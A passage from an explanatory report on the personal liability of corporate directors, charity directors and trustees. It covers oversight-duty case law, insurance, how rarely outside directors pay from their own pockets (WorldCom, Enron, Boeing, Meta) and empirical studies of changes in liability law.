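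Suits over false statements that affect ordinary trading usually rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act instead. Investors must show that the director knew the statement was false or was extremely reckless about its truth, and must present facts that strongly suggest this before they can obtain internal documents. Black and colleagues report, from preliminary data, that investors named outside directors in half of the section 11 cases from 2000 to 2003 but only 13 percent of the section 10(b) cases.

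Even under section 11, directors of a solvent company are fairly safe from having to pay. The company is liable whether or not anyone was at fault, and it has far more money than they do. The Securities and Exchange Commission considers it against public policy for companies to indemnify directors for section 11 damages, but settlements usually avoid this restriction because the defendants admit no wrongdoing.

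If the company is bankrupt, investors may try to collect damages from its directors. Outside directors who did not knowingly break the law generally owe only a share of the damages that reflects their responsibility. If investors lost $200 million and a jury assigned one director 2 percent of the blame, she would owe $4 million. If other defendants could not pay their shares, hers could rise by half, to $6 million. Executives, auditors and investment banks can owe much more, which makes them more attractive to sue.

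### Insurance that covers only individuals

In an ordinary policy, the company and its leaders share one limit, so a large securities suit against the company can use up the money before the directors need it. A policy that covers only individuals avoids this. Companies can also buy outside directors a separate policy, which executives cannot exhaust with their legal fees or endanger through fraud.

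The chip company Nvidia has up to $950 million of insurance for its directors and officers but none for its own liability in securities suits, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia's Insurance Protects Board But Not Company Coffers From Litigation* (2026). The vast majority of American public companies buy both kinds of insurance. Nvidia has more than $50 billion in cash, and insurance experts suggested that it saw little value in paying insurers to take on that risk.

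In November 2026 a shareholder brought a derivative suit against Nvidia's board. The complaint alleges that the directors failed to oversee the company and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and ignored concerns about Megaspeed, a customer that American authorities have scrutinized for possibly diverting chips to China. *Nvidia and Board Still Face Legal Risks After Jensen Huang's Return* (Hals, 2026) reports that a committee of independent directors was still investigating in late November.

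Nvidia could not reimburse its directors for damages in a derivative suit, however much cash it has, so the insurance matters most in such a suit. The policy would cover a $200 million settlement more than four times over. To win, the shareholder would have to prove that the directors failed to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, which is very hard.

### The oversight duty and bad faith

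The duty to monitor comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. The practice cost the company about $250 million. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about directors' duties, approved a settlement and set out what directors must do. According to Boessenecker and Phadke, directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor its reports. In its Caremark opinion, the court called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

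In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The court ruled for the directors because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew it was failing. But the court held that a director who fails to act in good faith breaches her duty of loyalty. A charter cannot excuse such a breach, so an exculpation clause does not protect directors against a successful oversight claim.

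Bad faith includes "a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", as the Court of Chancery put it in a case about Disney, so a director can act in bad faith without taking a bribe or wanting to harm the company. A pump company director who skims a safety report and misses the warning is careless, and a charter can excuse her. If she reads it, understands that patients are in danger and that it is her job to act, and does nothing, she is acting in bad faith, and a charter cannot excuse her, even though the harm to patients is the same. Directors seldom admit to knowingly ignoring a duty, so judges have to infer it from what the board did and recorded.

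For more than two decades, oversight suits almost always failed. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The directors had no committee or regular board process for food safety, the most important risk for a company that sells only food. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was enough for a claim of bad faith to proceed. In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the records showed no director asking for more written information about it, even after the first crash.

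Judges have since dismissed many weaker suits. In a case about billing at the pharmacy chain Walgreens, the court held that directors must oversee the company in good faith but need not use a system that plaintiffs like. In *Conte v. Greenberg*, a case about executives' perks, the court observed that ignoring a sufficiently grave risk can by itself suggest bad faith, but that more evidence of bad faith is needed when the problem is minor. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) describes a ruling that directors' duty of oversight concerns compliance inside the company and doesn't extend to detecting misconduct by third parties, even when the company has a lot of money at stake.

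After the crashes, Boeing's board created a safety committee and changed how it oversaw aircraft safety, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) describes. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again. They argued that the board had kept its production targets despite knowing of safety risks. The court dismissed the suit in August 2026. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the judge found that the shareholders had not alleged that the targets broke the law, and that knowing of general safety risks was not enough to show bad faith. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) concludes that a shareholder needs "fairly extreme facts" to avoid dismissal.

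Directors can still lose such motions. In another 2026 ruling, the court allowed claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond in good faith to clear warnings of sexual misconduct (Akin Gump, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, 2026). But plaintiffs who survive a motion to dismiss still have to prove their claims. The first trial of an oversight claim, against Blue Bell's directors, ended only in March 2026, after more than a decade of litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would win, although some of their testimony about how problems reached the board had troubled the court.

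The oversight duty gives directors a good reason to set up a safety committee, hold regular meetings and keep full minutes, but much less reason to make the committee effective. A board that discusses a serious danger, accepts it and breaks no law is in a much stronger legal position than one that never discussed it, even if the public is equally at risk. Shareholders can also recover only what the company lost, so injuries to other people count only to the extent that they cost the company money.

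Nobody knows how courts will apply this duty to AI risk. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about it, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* gives them strong protection against suits over how they do so. A director satisfies her duties in this balancing if her decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself make her conflicted.

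If a director without a conflict of interest fails to balance the interests, the failure does not count as bad faith or a breach of her duty of loyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnification, unless the charter provides otherwise. The company can therefore excuse her from damages, and a shareholder who wins may get only an order to change the decision.

The Court of Chancery applied this protection in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash. A committee of independent directors had approved a rescue that could raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders when selling control, but that the court did not impose this duty on MPower's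 directors. It dismissed the suit under section 365 because the shareholders accepted that the directors were disinterested and challenged only how well they had looked for other offers, not how the committee had weighed the other interests.

Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million in shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent. At a private company worth $50 billion, plaintiffs would need about $1 billion in stock, but only $2 million if the same company were listed. The threshold covers only these suits, so smaller shareholders can probably still bring an ordinary oversight claim.

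The law gives no such right to the people whose interests the directors must weigh. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty because of those interests. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### Charities

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the state's attorney general sues on the public's behalf. The attorney general can investigate a charity and ask a court to recover misused money, block a transaction or remove directors. Other directors can usually sue too, but donors and the people the charity serves generally cannot unless they have a special interest that sets them apart from the rest of the public.

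Even that exception may be shrinking. The Florida Senate's *Florida Trust Code* (2025) summarizes a state law on charitable trusts run from Florida. Once the attorney general steps in to enforce such a trust, nobody else may represent the public's interest in it. Enforcement depends heavily on one official, who has many other responsibilities and may not hear of a problem inside a charity until it has done serious harm.

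The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects unpaid charity directors from many suits by outsiders. It covers volunteers, including directors and trustees, who receive no more than $500 a year in place of pay, apart from reasonable expenses. If such a director carelessly harms someone while doing her job for the charity, she is generally not personally liable. The act does not protect her from liability for harm caused by gross negligence, recklessness, deliberate or criminal misconduct, or a "conscious, flagrant indifference" to the safety of the person she harmed. Nor does it stop the charity from suing her or the injured person from suing the charity.

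### Purpose trusts

An ordinary private trust has beneficiaries, such as the founder's children, who can sue a careless trustee. Delaware also allows trusts that serve a purpose and have no beneficiaries. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) notes that people use them to look after car collections and cryogenically preserved bodies, and increasingly to guide the long-term management of a business.

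Someone else has to hold these trustees to the trust's purpose. The trust's founding document can name this person, whom Delaware law calls an enforcer, or the Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody is available. The founder may also sue. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which changed the rules in August 2025, lets the founding document give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. Unless the document provides otherwise, someone with an interest in the purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" is not enough. According to Morley and colleagues, the company and sufficiently large groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce Anthropic's trust.

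Delaware also lets a trust shield its trustees from far more liability than a company can shield its directors from. Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, a trust's founding document can remove liability for anything except a trustee's own "wilful misconduct". The statute defines this as intentional wrongdoing that is malicious or meant to defraud or gain an unconscionable advantage, and it expressly excludes gross negligence and recklessness.

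Suppose a trust elects most of the pump company's directors. A trustee reads the warning about the pumps, understands it and decides not to raise it because she dislikes conflict. A director who did this could face a claim of bad faith that no charter could excuse. But the trustee meant no harm and gained no money, so under the statute's wording her trust could excuse her completely.

| Conduct | Company director with exculpation | Unpaid charity director sued by an outsider | Delaware trustee with the broadest exculpation |
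|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Grossly negligent | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Consciously ignores a serious danger | Not protected | Not protected | Protected, unless malicious or seeking unfair gain |
| Commits fraud | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

A trust does not have to use all of this freedom, and its founder may want trustees to face more than the minimum liability. But capable people may refuse a post with a small fee and no equity if it puts their savings at risk, so founders have a reason to offer generous protection.

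### The people who bear the risk

A patient injured by one of the faulty pumps can sue the company. She can also sue a director who personally took part in causing her injuries, but a director who failed to oversee the managers is usually not liable to her. Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company, and only the company or its shareholders can enforce it while the company is solvent.

Buying stock after the injury would not help the patient, because a derivative plaintiff must generally have owned shares when the wrong occurred. Even if she had owned some then, any damages would go to the company. If it were a public benefit corporation, she would also need the required amount of stock to challenge how the directors had weighed her safety against profit. If a charity controlled the company, she could complain to the attorney general, who would not have to act. If a purpose trust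 controlled it, being a concerned member of the public would not entitle her to enforce the trust.

Someone who has not yet been harmed has even fewer options. A person who expects to need a pump next year and suspects that the board is ignoring a defect generally has no injury to sue over. She can warn a regulator, the press or the directors, but she usually cannot ask a court to make the directors do their job.

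## How often outside directors have paid with their own money

Outside directors hardly ever pay with their own money. Black and colleagues looked for every case between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of an American public company had paid damages, a settlement or legal fees out of their own pockets, and found thirteen. Ten of these concerned poor oversight, and in nine of the ten the company was insolvent.

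### The search for cases

No public record shows who pays to settle a shareholder suit. Settlement papers often leave the source of the money unclear, sometimes on purpose. Black and colleagues searched legal databases, news stories and SEC releases, then telephoned senior lawyers at 24 firms that represent plaintiffs and 67 that mainly represent defendants or insurers, as well as executives at eight large insurers and seven insurance brokers. When someone remembered a director paying, they checked with others who had worked on the case. Fairly often, an insurer or the company had actually paid, or the director was really an executive.

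Investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies from 1991 to 2004, and 1,754 of them had settled by the end of 2004. Only 37 securities suits for damages had gone through trial to judgment since 1980, and outside directors were still defendants in eight of them when the trial began. Investors won damages from an outside director once, in a case about the disk drive maker MiniScribe. The director had founded an investment bank that put money into the company, and the bank paid on his behalf.

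Black and colleagues also found 17 trials in which shareholders sought damages from outside directors under state corporate law. The shareholders won six, but directors paid only in *Van Gorkom*. That case settled for $23.5 million, of which Trans Union's insurance covered $10 million. The family that controlled the buyer covered the other $13.5 million and asked the directors to give a tenth of that to charity, which came to $135,000 each. Van Gorkom himself made the gift for several directors who would have struggled to afford it.

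The ten cases about oversight were as follows.

| Company | What outside directors paid | Why they had to pay |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | $24.75 million | Bankrupt, claims far above the insurance limit, insurers disputed coverage |
| Enron | $14.5 million | Bankrupt, claims far above the insurance limit |
| Independent Energy | Less than half of $2 million | Bankrupt, little insurance, insurer disputed coverage |
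| Unnamed company A | Mid-six-figure sums from several directors | Insolvent, little insurance, insurer disputed coverage |
| Trans Union | $135,000 each, to charity | Solvent, but the settlement exceeded the insurance |
| Unnamed company B | $300,000 to $400,000 in total | Bankrupt, little insurance, one insurer also bankrupt |
| Ramtek | $300,000 plus legal fees | Insolvent, no insurance |
| Baldwin-United | Legal fees | Insolvent, no insurance |
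| Unnamed company C | Part of their legal fees | Insolvent, insurers denied coverage |
| Peregrine Systems | Some legal fees, with the case still open in 2006 | Bankrupt, insurers disputed coverage |

Several of these cases are unlikely to recur. Ramtek was a computer graphics company in Silicon Valley, where public companies in the 1980s often went without insurance, hoping this would give investors less reason to sue. This did not work because a plaintiff's lawyer could not find out whether a company was insured until after suing. Almost every public company now has insurance.

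Regulators added little to the total. Black and colleagues found no case in which the SEC had obtained a civil penalty from an outside director for poor oversight. The agency had barred one such director, Rudolph Peselman of Chancellor Corp., from serving as a director or officer of any public company. It had also occasionally published reports that criticized directors by name, which could hurt their reputations but did not directly cost them money.

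### WorldCom and Enron

The telecommunications company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after its executives overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Investors who had bought its bonds claimed about $11 billion from the directors under section 11 of the Securities Act, under which directors can be liable for carelessness alone. WorldCom had $100 million of insurance, and legal fees had already used up $15 million of it.

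The insurers tried to cancel the rest, alleging that the company had lied when it applied for the policy. Innocent directors can also lose their coverage over such a lie unless the policy treats each person separately, and WorldCom's did not. The insurers eventually paid $35 million, and the twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million of their own money. Eleven of them gave up about 20 percent of their combined wealth, not counting their main homes, retirement accounts and some marital property. The twelfth, the board's chairman, settled separately.

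Investigators found no evidence that these directors had known about the false accounts. The auditor had assured them that there were no problems. But the investigators thought the audit committee was so passive that it would have noticed only the most blatant fraud, and they criticized the board for approving multi-billion-dollar deals on almost no information. The investors' lawyer tested his case on four mock juries, which on average assigned the directors 20 percent of the blame. That share would have made them liable for $2.2 billion. Even 1 percent, or $110 million, would have exceeded the policy's limit.

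When Enron's directors settled, its insurers had stopped disputing coverage and $200 million of a $350 million policy was left. But investors were claiming about $25 billion from everyone involved, including $1 billion under section 11, and legal fees were using up $6.5 million of the insurance a month. Ten outside directors paid investors $13 million of their own money. Enron's outside directors paid another $1.5 million to the US Department of Labor, which had accused them of failing to protect employees' pension plans.

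The $13 million that Enron's directors paid was a tenth of what they had received for selling Enron stock while false accounts kept its price up. A director who had never owned any stock would have owed nothing under this formula, but she would have had to pay under WorldCom's, which was based on personal wealth.

In both cases the investors' representatives were public institutions that insisted on personal payments. A New York State pension fund led the WorldCom suit, and Alan Hevesi, the state official in charge of the fund, said he wanted to send "a strong message" to directors everywhere. The personal payments added little to what investors recovered. In the WorldCom case, outside directors contributed about 0.4 percent of the more than $6 billion that investors recovered from all the defendants.

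### The "perfect storm"

Many lawyers and journalists expected other investors to start demanding personal payments too. Black and colleagues thought such demands would rarely succeed except in what they called a "perfect storm", when the company is insolvent and the claims exceed its remaining assets and insurance. Investors must also have a strong case against the directors, which usually means a large section 11 claim, and some of the people at fault must be rich enough to make a trial worthwhile.

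Suppose a bankrupt company's insurer offers investors the last $50 million of its policy. If they refuse, the defendants' lawyers will spend $15 million of it on a trial, which the investors have an even chance of winning. To do better than the settlement, they would need to collect more than $100 million if they won. The policy would provide only $35 million, so the rest would have to come from the defendants. If there were ten directors, each would need more than $6.5 million that a court could reach. The investors' own costs and the delay would raise that figure.

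Under section 11, rich co-defendants can also put outside directors at risk. WorldCom's directors first agreed to settle in January 2005, while the investment banks that had sold its bonds were still fighting the case. The judge ruled that if the directors settled separately, the banks' share of any damages would fall by the directors' full percentage of the blame, not just by the amount they had paid. If the directors were 20 percent to blame for $11 billion in damages, a settlement of about $20 million could have cost the investors $2.2 billion. The deal collapsed, and the investors revived it only after the banks had settled too.

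The remaining oversight cases mostly fit the "can't afford to win" pattern, in which winning would cost a director without adequate insurance more than settling. *Van Gorkom* fits neither pattern, but exculpation now protects directors from liability for that kind of carelessness.

Even if all thirteen cases had come from the 3,239 federal securities suits, directors would have paid in only 0.4 percent of those suits. A 0.4 percent chance of paying $2.1 million, the average for each WorldCom director, is an expected cost of about $8,000. Based on Srinivasan's data, a director loses an estimated 0.31 of a board seat after a serious restatement, which is worth between $78,000 and $310,000. The risk of payment is higher for a director whom investors sue, and much higher if the company is bankrupt. But for most directors of companies with false accounts, losing other work is probably the larger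 financial penalty.

### Other countries

Cheffins and Black (2006), in *Outside Director Liability Across Countries*, found that outside directors in Britain, Germany, Australia, Canada, France and Japan very rarely paid with their own money, as in America, even though American directors face many more lawsuits. All six countries require directors to act with care and let investors sue over misleading information, but there are obstacles to suing, which differ from those in America.

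In all six countries, the loser of a lawsuit must pay at least part of the winner's legal costs. This discourages investors from adding outside directors to a suit just to pressure the company. None of the six had a well-established equivalent of the American class action, which lets many small investors share the cost of one case. Boards usually decided whether the company should sue, and in most of these countries a shareholder who sued on its behalf was unlikely to recover her costs.

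Derivative suits became common in Japan after the country cut filing fees and let successful shareholders recover their lawyers' fees. More companies then bought insurance, and a new law allowed them to limit an outside director's liability to two years' pay, or roughly $80,000 to $100,000 at a large company. In a companion paper on policy, Black and colleagues write that politicians and insurers respond with new protections whenever a country's directors seem likely to start paying with their own money. The Kangmei case in China, which they did not study, was a later exception.

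Outside the United States, the main danger to directors comes from government agencies, which may sue to set an example even when the case costs more than it recovers. Inattentive outside directors in Australia paid in several such cases. One went bankrupt from the liability after Water Wheel collapsed, and another, at Clifford Corporation, had to keep working to pay off a modest judgment. In the six countries, Cheffins and Black found only two bankrupt companies whose outside directors had definitely paid without a regulator leading the case. Both companies had also listed their shares in America, and the payments arose from American lawsuits.

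Private plaintiffs who want to make an example of directors can also fail. After the British insurer Equitable Life nearly collapsed, its new board sued the old one, including an outside director worth more than £300 million. The company dropped its claims against the outside directors during the trial in 2005, when the case was clearly going badly. The outside directors paid nothing, but one complained that you could "lose four years of your life" without any redress.

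### Large settlements since 2005

Some of the largest settlements in oversight suits came after Black and colleagues finished their search. These settlements are public because a court must approve the settlement of a derivative suit. Most of the thirteen earlier cases were small and got little or no publicity, and similar ones today would be just as hard to find, so the recent record shows who paid in prominent cases but not how often directors paid overall.

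Boeing's directors settled in 2021 over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The settlement was for $237.5 million, and the crashes had cost the company more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). Insurers paid the settlement to Boeing. The directors did not have to pay anything and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes*. The company agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement*.

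In Meta's case, investors accused the directors of failing to stop Facebook's repeated violations of its users' privacy, and of agreeing to pay regulators $5 billion partly to protect the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion. The parties settled for $190 million in July 2025, after one day of testimony, and a Delaware court approved the deal in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026)). The case was the first oversight claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), but the parties settled before the court ruled on it.

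Insurance also covered the Meta settlement, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. Zuckerberg, one of the richest people in the world, could easily have paid the whole amount himself. But investors have reason to pursue a director's own money mainly when the insurance is too small, and here they could collect a large sum without risking the rest of the trial.

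In November 2026 the payments company Block agreed to a similar settlement. Shareholders had alleged that poor compliance let fraud spread on its Cash App service. Insurers will pay Block $150 million if a federal judge in California approves the deal (Law360's *Block Inc. Makes $150M Deal To End Cash App Fraud Suit*). Block itself has tentatively agreed to pay more than $760 million to end a Justice Department investigation into the same problem (Law360's *Block Seeks $764M Deal To End DOJ Cash App Fraud Probe*).

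Other suits have produced no payment. In August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the failures behind the 2024 door-plug accident (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*). UnitedHealth's directors are still defending a suit in Minnesota, where shareholders allege that the board ignored risks for years before a huge data breach and other failures (Tozzi and Voreacos 2026, *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses*).

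Boeing, Meta and Block were all solvent and, as Black and colleagues' analysis would predict, insurers paid, even though all three settlements were larger than WorldCom's entire insurance policy. The amount in a headline about directors "agreeing to pay" is therefore very weak evidence of what the directors themselves lost.

### Giving back money they should not have had

Directors are more likely to pay with their own money when they have profited from the wrongdoing. The company's solvency then gives them little protection, and insurance generally does not cover illegal profits. Three of the thirteen cases Black and colleagues found involved conflicts of interest or directors' own pay. The largest concerned Frank Walsh, an outside director of the conglomerate Tyco, who had secretly received $20 million for helping to arrange an acquisition. He returned the full amount, although he had already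 given half of it to charity, and paid a $2.5 million fine.

The directors of Lone Star Steakhouse, a restaurant company, had lowered the exercise price of their own stock options. They reversed this in a settlement, and one who had already exercised his options gave back the extra profit. In the remaining case, directors of Fuqua Industries had approved a deal that benefited an insider. They had not profited themselves, but they paid undisclosed amounts because their insurer had gone bankrupt.

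In 2023 Tesla's directors agreed to return about $735 million in cash, stock and options to settle a derivative suit that accused them of overpaying themselves. This was nearly 19 times as much as the outside directors of Enron and WorldCom paid together. But the suit was about directors' pay, so we can learn little from it about what happens to directors who fail to supervise managers. Including the settlement in a total of payments for poor oversight would make the personal risk look much greater than it is.

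An unpaid charity director or a trustee with a small fixed fee has little or no pay to return, so she has almost nothing to fear from this kind of liability unless she takes money from the organization in some other way.

### What the count leaves out

Black and colleagues probably missed some payments, because some law firms declined to take part and memories of older cases had faded. Three of the ten oversight cases on their list came from people who would not name the company. Black and colleagues doubted that they had missed many payments, since they had spoken to most of the large insurers and to the law firms that handled much of this litigation.

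They also did not count payments for insider trading or search systematically for payments by directors of failed banks, whose insurance once excluded claims by banking regulators. The directors of one public bank in Dallas did pay to settle such a claim. The search also excluded charities and trusts, so it gives no estimate of how often their overseers pay.

Directors can suffer a good deal even if they lose no money in the end. In a lawsuit over Friedman's Jewelers, the insurer refused to cover the outside directors' legal fees while the case went on, so they had to pay the fees themselves and wait to learn whether they would be reimbursed. Equitable Life's former directors spent years defending themselves in public.

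The count also leaves out what shareholders pay. Companies buy directors' insurance with shareholders' money, and insurers presumably set premiums high enough to cover the settlements they expect. Boeing, for example, had itself bought the insurance that paid it $237.5 million. Over many companies and years, shareholders pay for most of these settlements through premiums, along with the lawyers' fees and the insurers' costs.

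A count of payments also cannot show how many careless boards were never sued. A low number could mean that directors are careful, that plaintiffs rarely discover carelessness, or that they see no profit in suing over it. The six-country comparison suggests that the cost of suing strongly affects how often plaintiffs sue, because derivative suits in Japan became common when that cost fell.

Directors may also fear lawsuits much more than the record justifies. When the outside directors of the insurer AIG met in 2005 to decide whether to dismiss its longtime chairman, they wanted their personal lawyers there, largely because of the WorldCom and Enron settlements. Cheffins and Black point out that those settlements arose under securities law, which had no bearing on the decision. A few famous payments may have influenced many directors who were in no real danger.

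### Whether so little risk is good policy

Black and colleagues thought this low level of risk might be sensible. If directors could easily lose their savings, capable people would refuse to serve, and those who did serve might become too cautious and spend too much time on procedure. Reputation and the unpleasantness of being sued would still give directors reasons to be careful. Cheffins and Black also thought that the six other countries "may well have gotten the level of risk about right".

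The main objection is that careless boards escape punishment. Lisa Fairfax argued in 2005 for legal liability to strengthen directors' duties. The record gives her argument some support, because whether directors pay depends mostly on things other than their conduct. Black and colleagues suggested that Disney's directors may have behaved as badly as those of Enron and WorldCom, or worse. But Disney was solvent, and its directors paid nothing. Black and colleagues called the system "deterrence by occasional lightning strike". A director can do more to avoid paying by checking the insurance policy than by questioning managers more closely.

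The case for low liability is also weaker where reputation is a poor substitute for it. Black and colleagues limited their conclusion to countries where reputation and other pressures outside the law give directors reasonable incentives. The same condition should apply to individual directors, and a retired trustee who wants no other post may lack those incentives.

A small fine that neither the company nor an insurer could reimburse would avoid some of the problems on both sides, because it would not ruin anyone and could depend on the director's own conduct rather than on whether the company went bankrupt. The SEC already required people who settled with it to pay civil penalties themselves, and in 2006 the likely maximum for an outside director was $100,000 per offense. That is less than a third of what an S&P 500 director now earns in a year, but it could be enough to make an unpaid charity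 director refuse the post.

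## What happened when liability was cut or raised

If fear of lawsuits makes directors careful, they should take less care when legislators or judges reduce the risk of being sued. Comparing well-protected directors with poorly protected ones is a weak test of this, because companies choose much of the protection themselves. A board that expects trouble may buy more insurance, and well-insured companies would then have more trouble even if insurance changed no one's behavior. Cause and effect can also run the other way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Corporate Cash Policy* (2019) points out that shareholders more often sue companies with a lot of cash, possibly because lawyers can get better settlements from them, so a link between lawsuits and cash doesn't show that lawsuits change how much cash managers keep.

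### Measuring the effect of a legal change

A new law or court ruling changes directors' liability risk at many companies at once, including those that did not seek the change. Researchers usually study the effects using difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed at the affected companies and subtract the change over the same period at similar companies elsewhere.

In July 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, made it harder for investors to bring class actions over false statements. Its ruling in a case about the computer maker Silicon Graphics required investors to allege specific facts that strongly suggested "deliberate recklessness", a stricter test than other appeals courts applied. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* (Masulis, Shen and Zou, 2024) cites an estimate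 that new class actions fell by 43 percent in these states in the second half of 1999, while they rose by an average of 14 percent in others, so the estimated effect of the ruling is a fall of 57 percentage points.

That figure is right only if lawsuits in the western states would also have risen by 14 percent without the ruling. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They cannot observe what would have happened, so they check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. Even if they did, some other event may have affected one group more. Many of the western companies were in technology, for example, and technology shares collapsed in 2000. Masulis and his colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without high-tech companies.

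### The exculpation statutes and Nevada's law

Many states followed Delaware in the late 1980s and let companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness. If investors thought the threat of damages kept directors careful, share prices should have fallen when companies removed it. Masulis and colleagues summarize three early studies, all with small samples, which found that share prices fell slightly or did not react measurably when directors gained more protection. They also cite Heron and Lewellen, who studied companies that moved their legal home to another state between 1980 and 1992 and found that share prices rose when a company said it was moving to limit directors' liability and so attract outside directors.

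Small share price reactions are unsurprising because outside directors almost never paid damages for carelessness even before the statutes. These reactions also show only what investors expected. Later studies examined what companies did. According to Masulis and colleagues, most of these studies found that protecting directors did more harm than good, because protected directors were less vigilant and took more risks. Studies that relied on differences in companies' own insurance or charters could not rule out that riskier companies had chosen more protection.

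Studies of the 1999 ruling avoid that problem. Masulis and colleagues report that affected companies restated their earnings more often afterward than similar companies elsewhere, and published fewer earnings forecasts. Their managers also did more to reach profit targets by changing the business itself, for instance by postponing useful spending. This suggests that class actions had kept financial reporting more honest. But the ruling protected companies and their executives, who prepare the accounts, as well as outside directors, so the studies cannot show how much of the change came from weaker oversight by directors.

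In 2001, Nevada went further than the exculpation statutes by sharply limiting the personal liability of both directors and officers. According to Delaware Lawyer (2024), the state wanted to raise its incorporation fees, and the bill's supporters argued that stronger protection would keep Nevada attractive despite the higher fees. Nevada's protection applies automatically, whereas a Delaware company needs its shareholders' approval to adopt exculpation.

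Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared Nevada companies with others before and after the law. Nevada companies lost value, and the loss was concentrated in those whose investors had the least protection and whose managers had the most room to serve themselves. Chief executives' pay became less closely tied to performance. The companies also had worse operating results and more restatements caused by errors.

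The errors are the most direct evidence on care, because an attentive audit committee might catch an honest mistake in the accounts. Here too, the law protected executives along with directors, so either group could have become less careful. The concentration of the losses suggests that liability mattered most where little else restrained managers.

### Laws that made derivative suits harder

Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed universal demand laws, which require a shareholder to ask the board to act before bringing a derivative suit, even when asking would be futile. The laws made it harder for shareholders to enforce directors' duties to the company but did not change the duties themselves.

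Several studies found that companies did better afterward. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2018) found that they spent more on research and produced more patents that drew on new knowledge, opened new technological fields for the company or attracted many citations. *The Dark Side of Shareholder Litigation* (Chu and Zhao, 2015) found that share prices responded better when these companies announced takeovers, and that the merged businesses performed better. Nguyen, Phan and Lee found that the laws increased companies' value, according to National Law Review's *Does Requiring Shareholder Demand Increase Firm Value?* *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies also disclosed more.

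Masulis and colleagues, however, list Ian Appel's 2016 study of the same laws among those that found a net cost from weaker discipline. The findings may conflict because companies adapted to the laws in different ways. *Litigation Risk and Managerial Contracting* (2019) found that many boards gave managers stronger incentives to take risks. Stock options can create such incentives. An executive with an option to buy shares at $30 gains $20 a share if the price rises to $50, but is no worse off if it falls to $10 than if it falls to $29. Companies that strengthened these incentives innovated more and had more extreme outcomes.

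For shareholders who own many companies, several large successes may outweigh a few failures, but people injured by a failed product do not share in the successes.

Companies affected by the 1999 ruling did the opposite. Masulis and colleagues cite a study in which these companies reduced their chief executives' incentives to take risks, apparently because they worried about false accounts. The type of lawsuit may explain the difference. Derivative suits often end with promises to improve governance and little or no money from directors, so some may discourage worthwhile risks without improving oversight much. Class actions over false statements seem to provide protection that companies cannot easily replace.

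These results also call for caution because dozens of researchers have used the same few legal changes to test different outcomes. If a law had no effect and researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent level, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. A result is more convincing when it fits findings from a different law in a different state, as the restatement findings from Nevada and the Ninth Circuit do.

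### Whether protection attracts better directors

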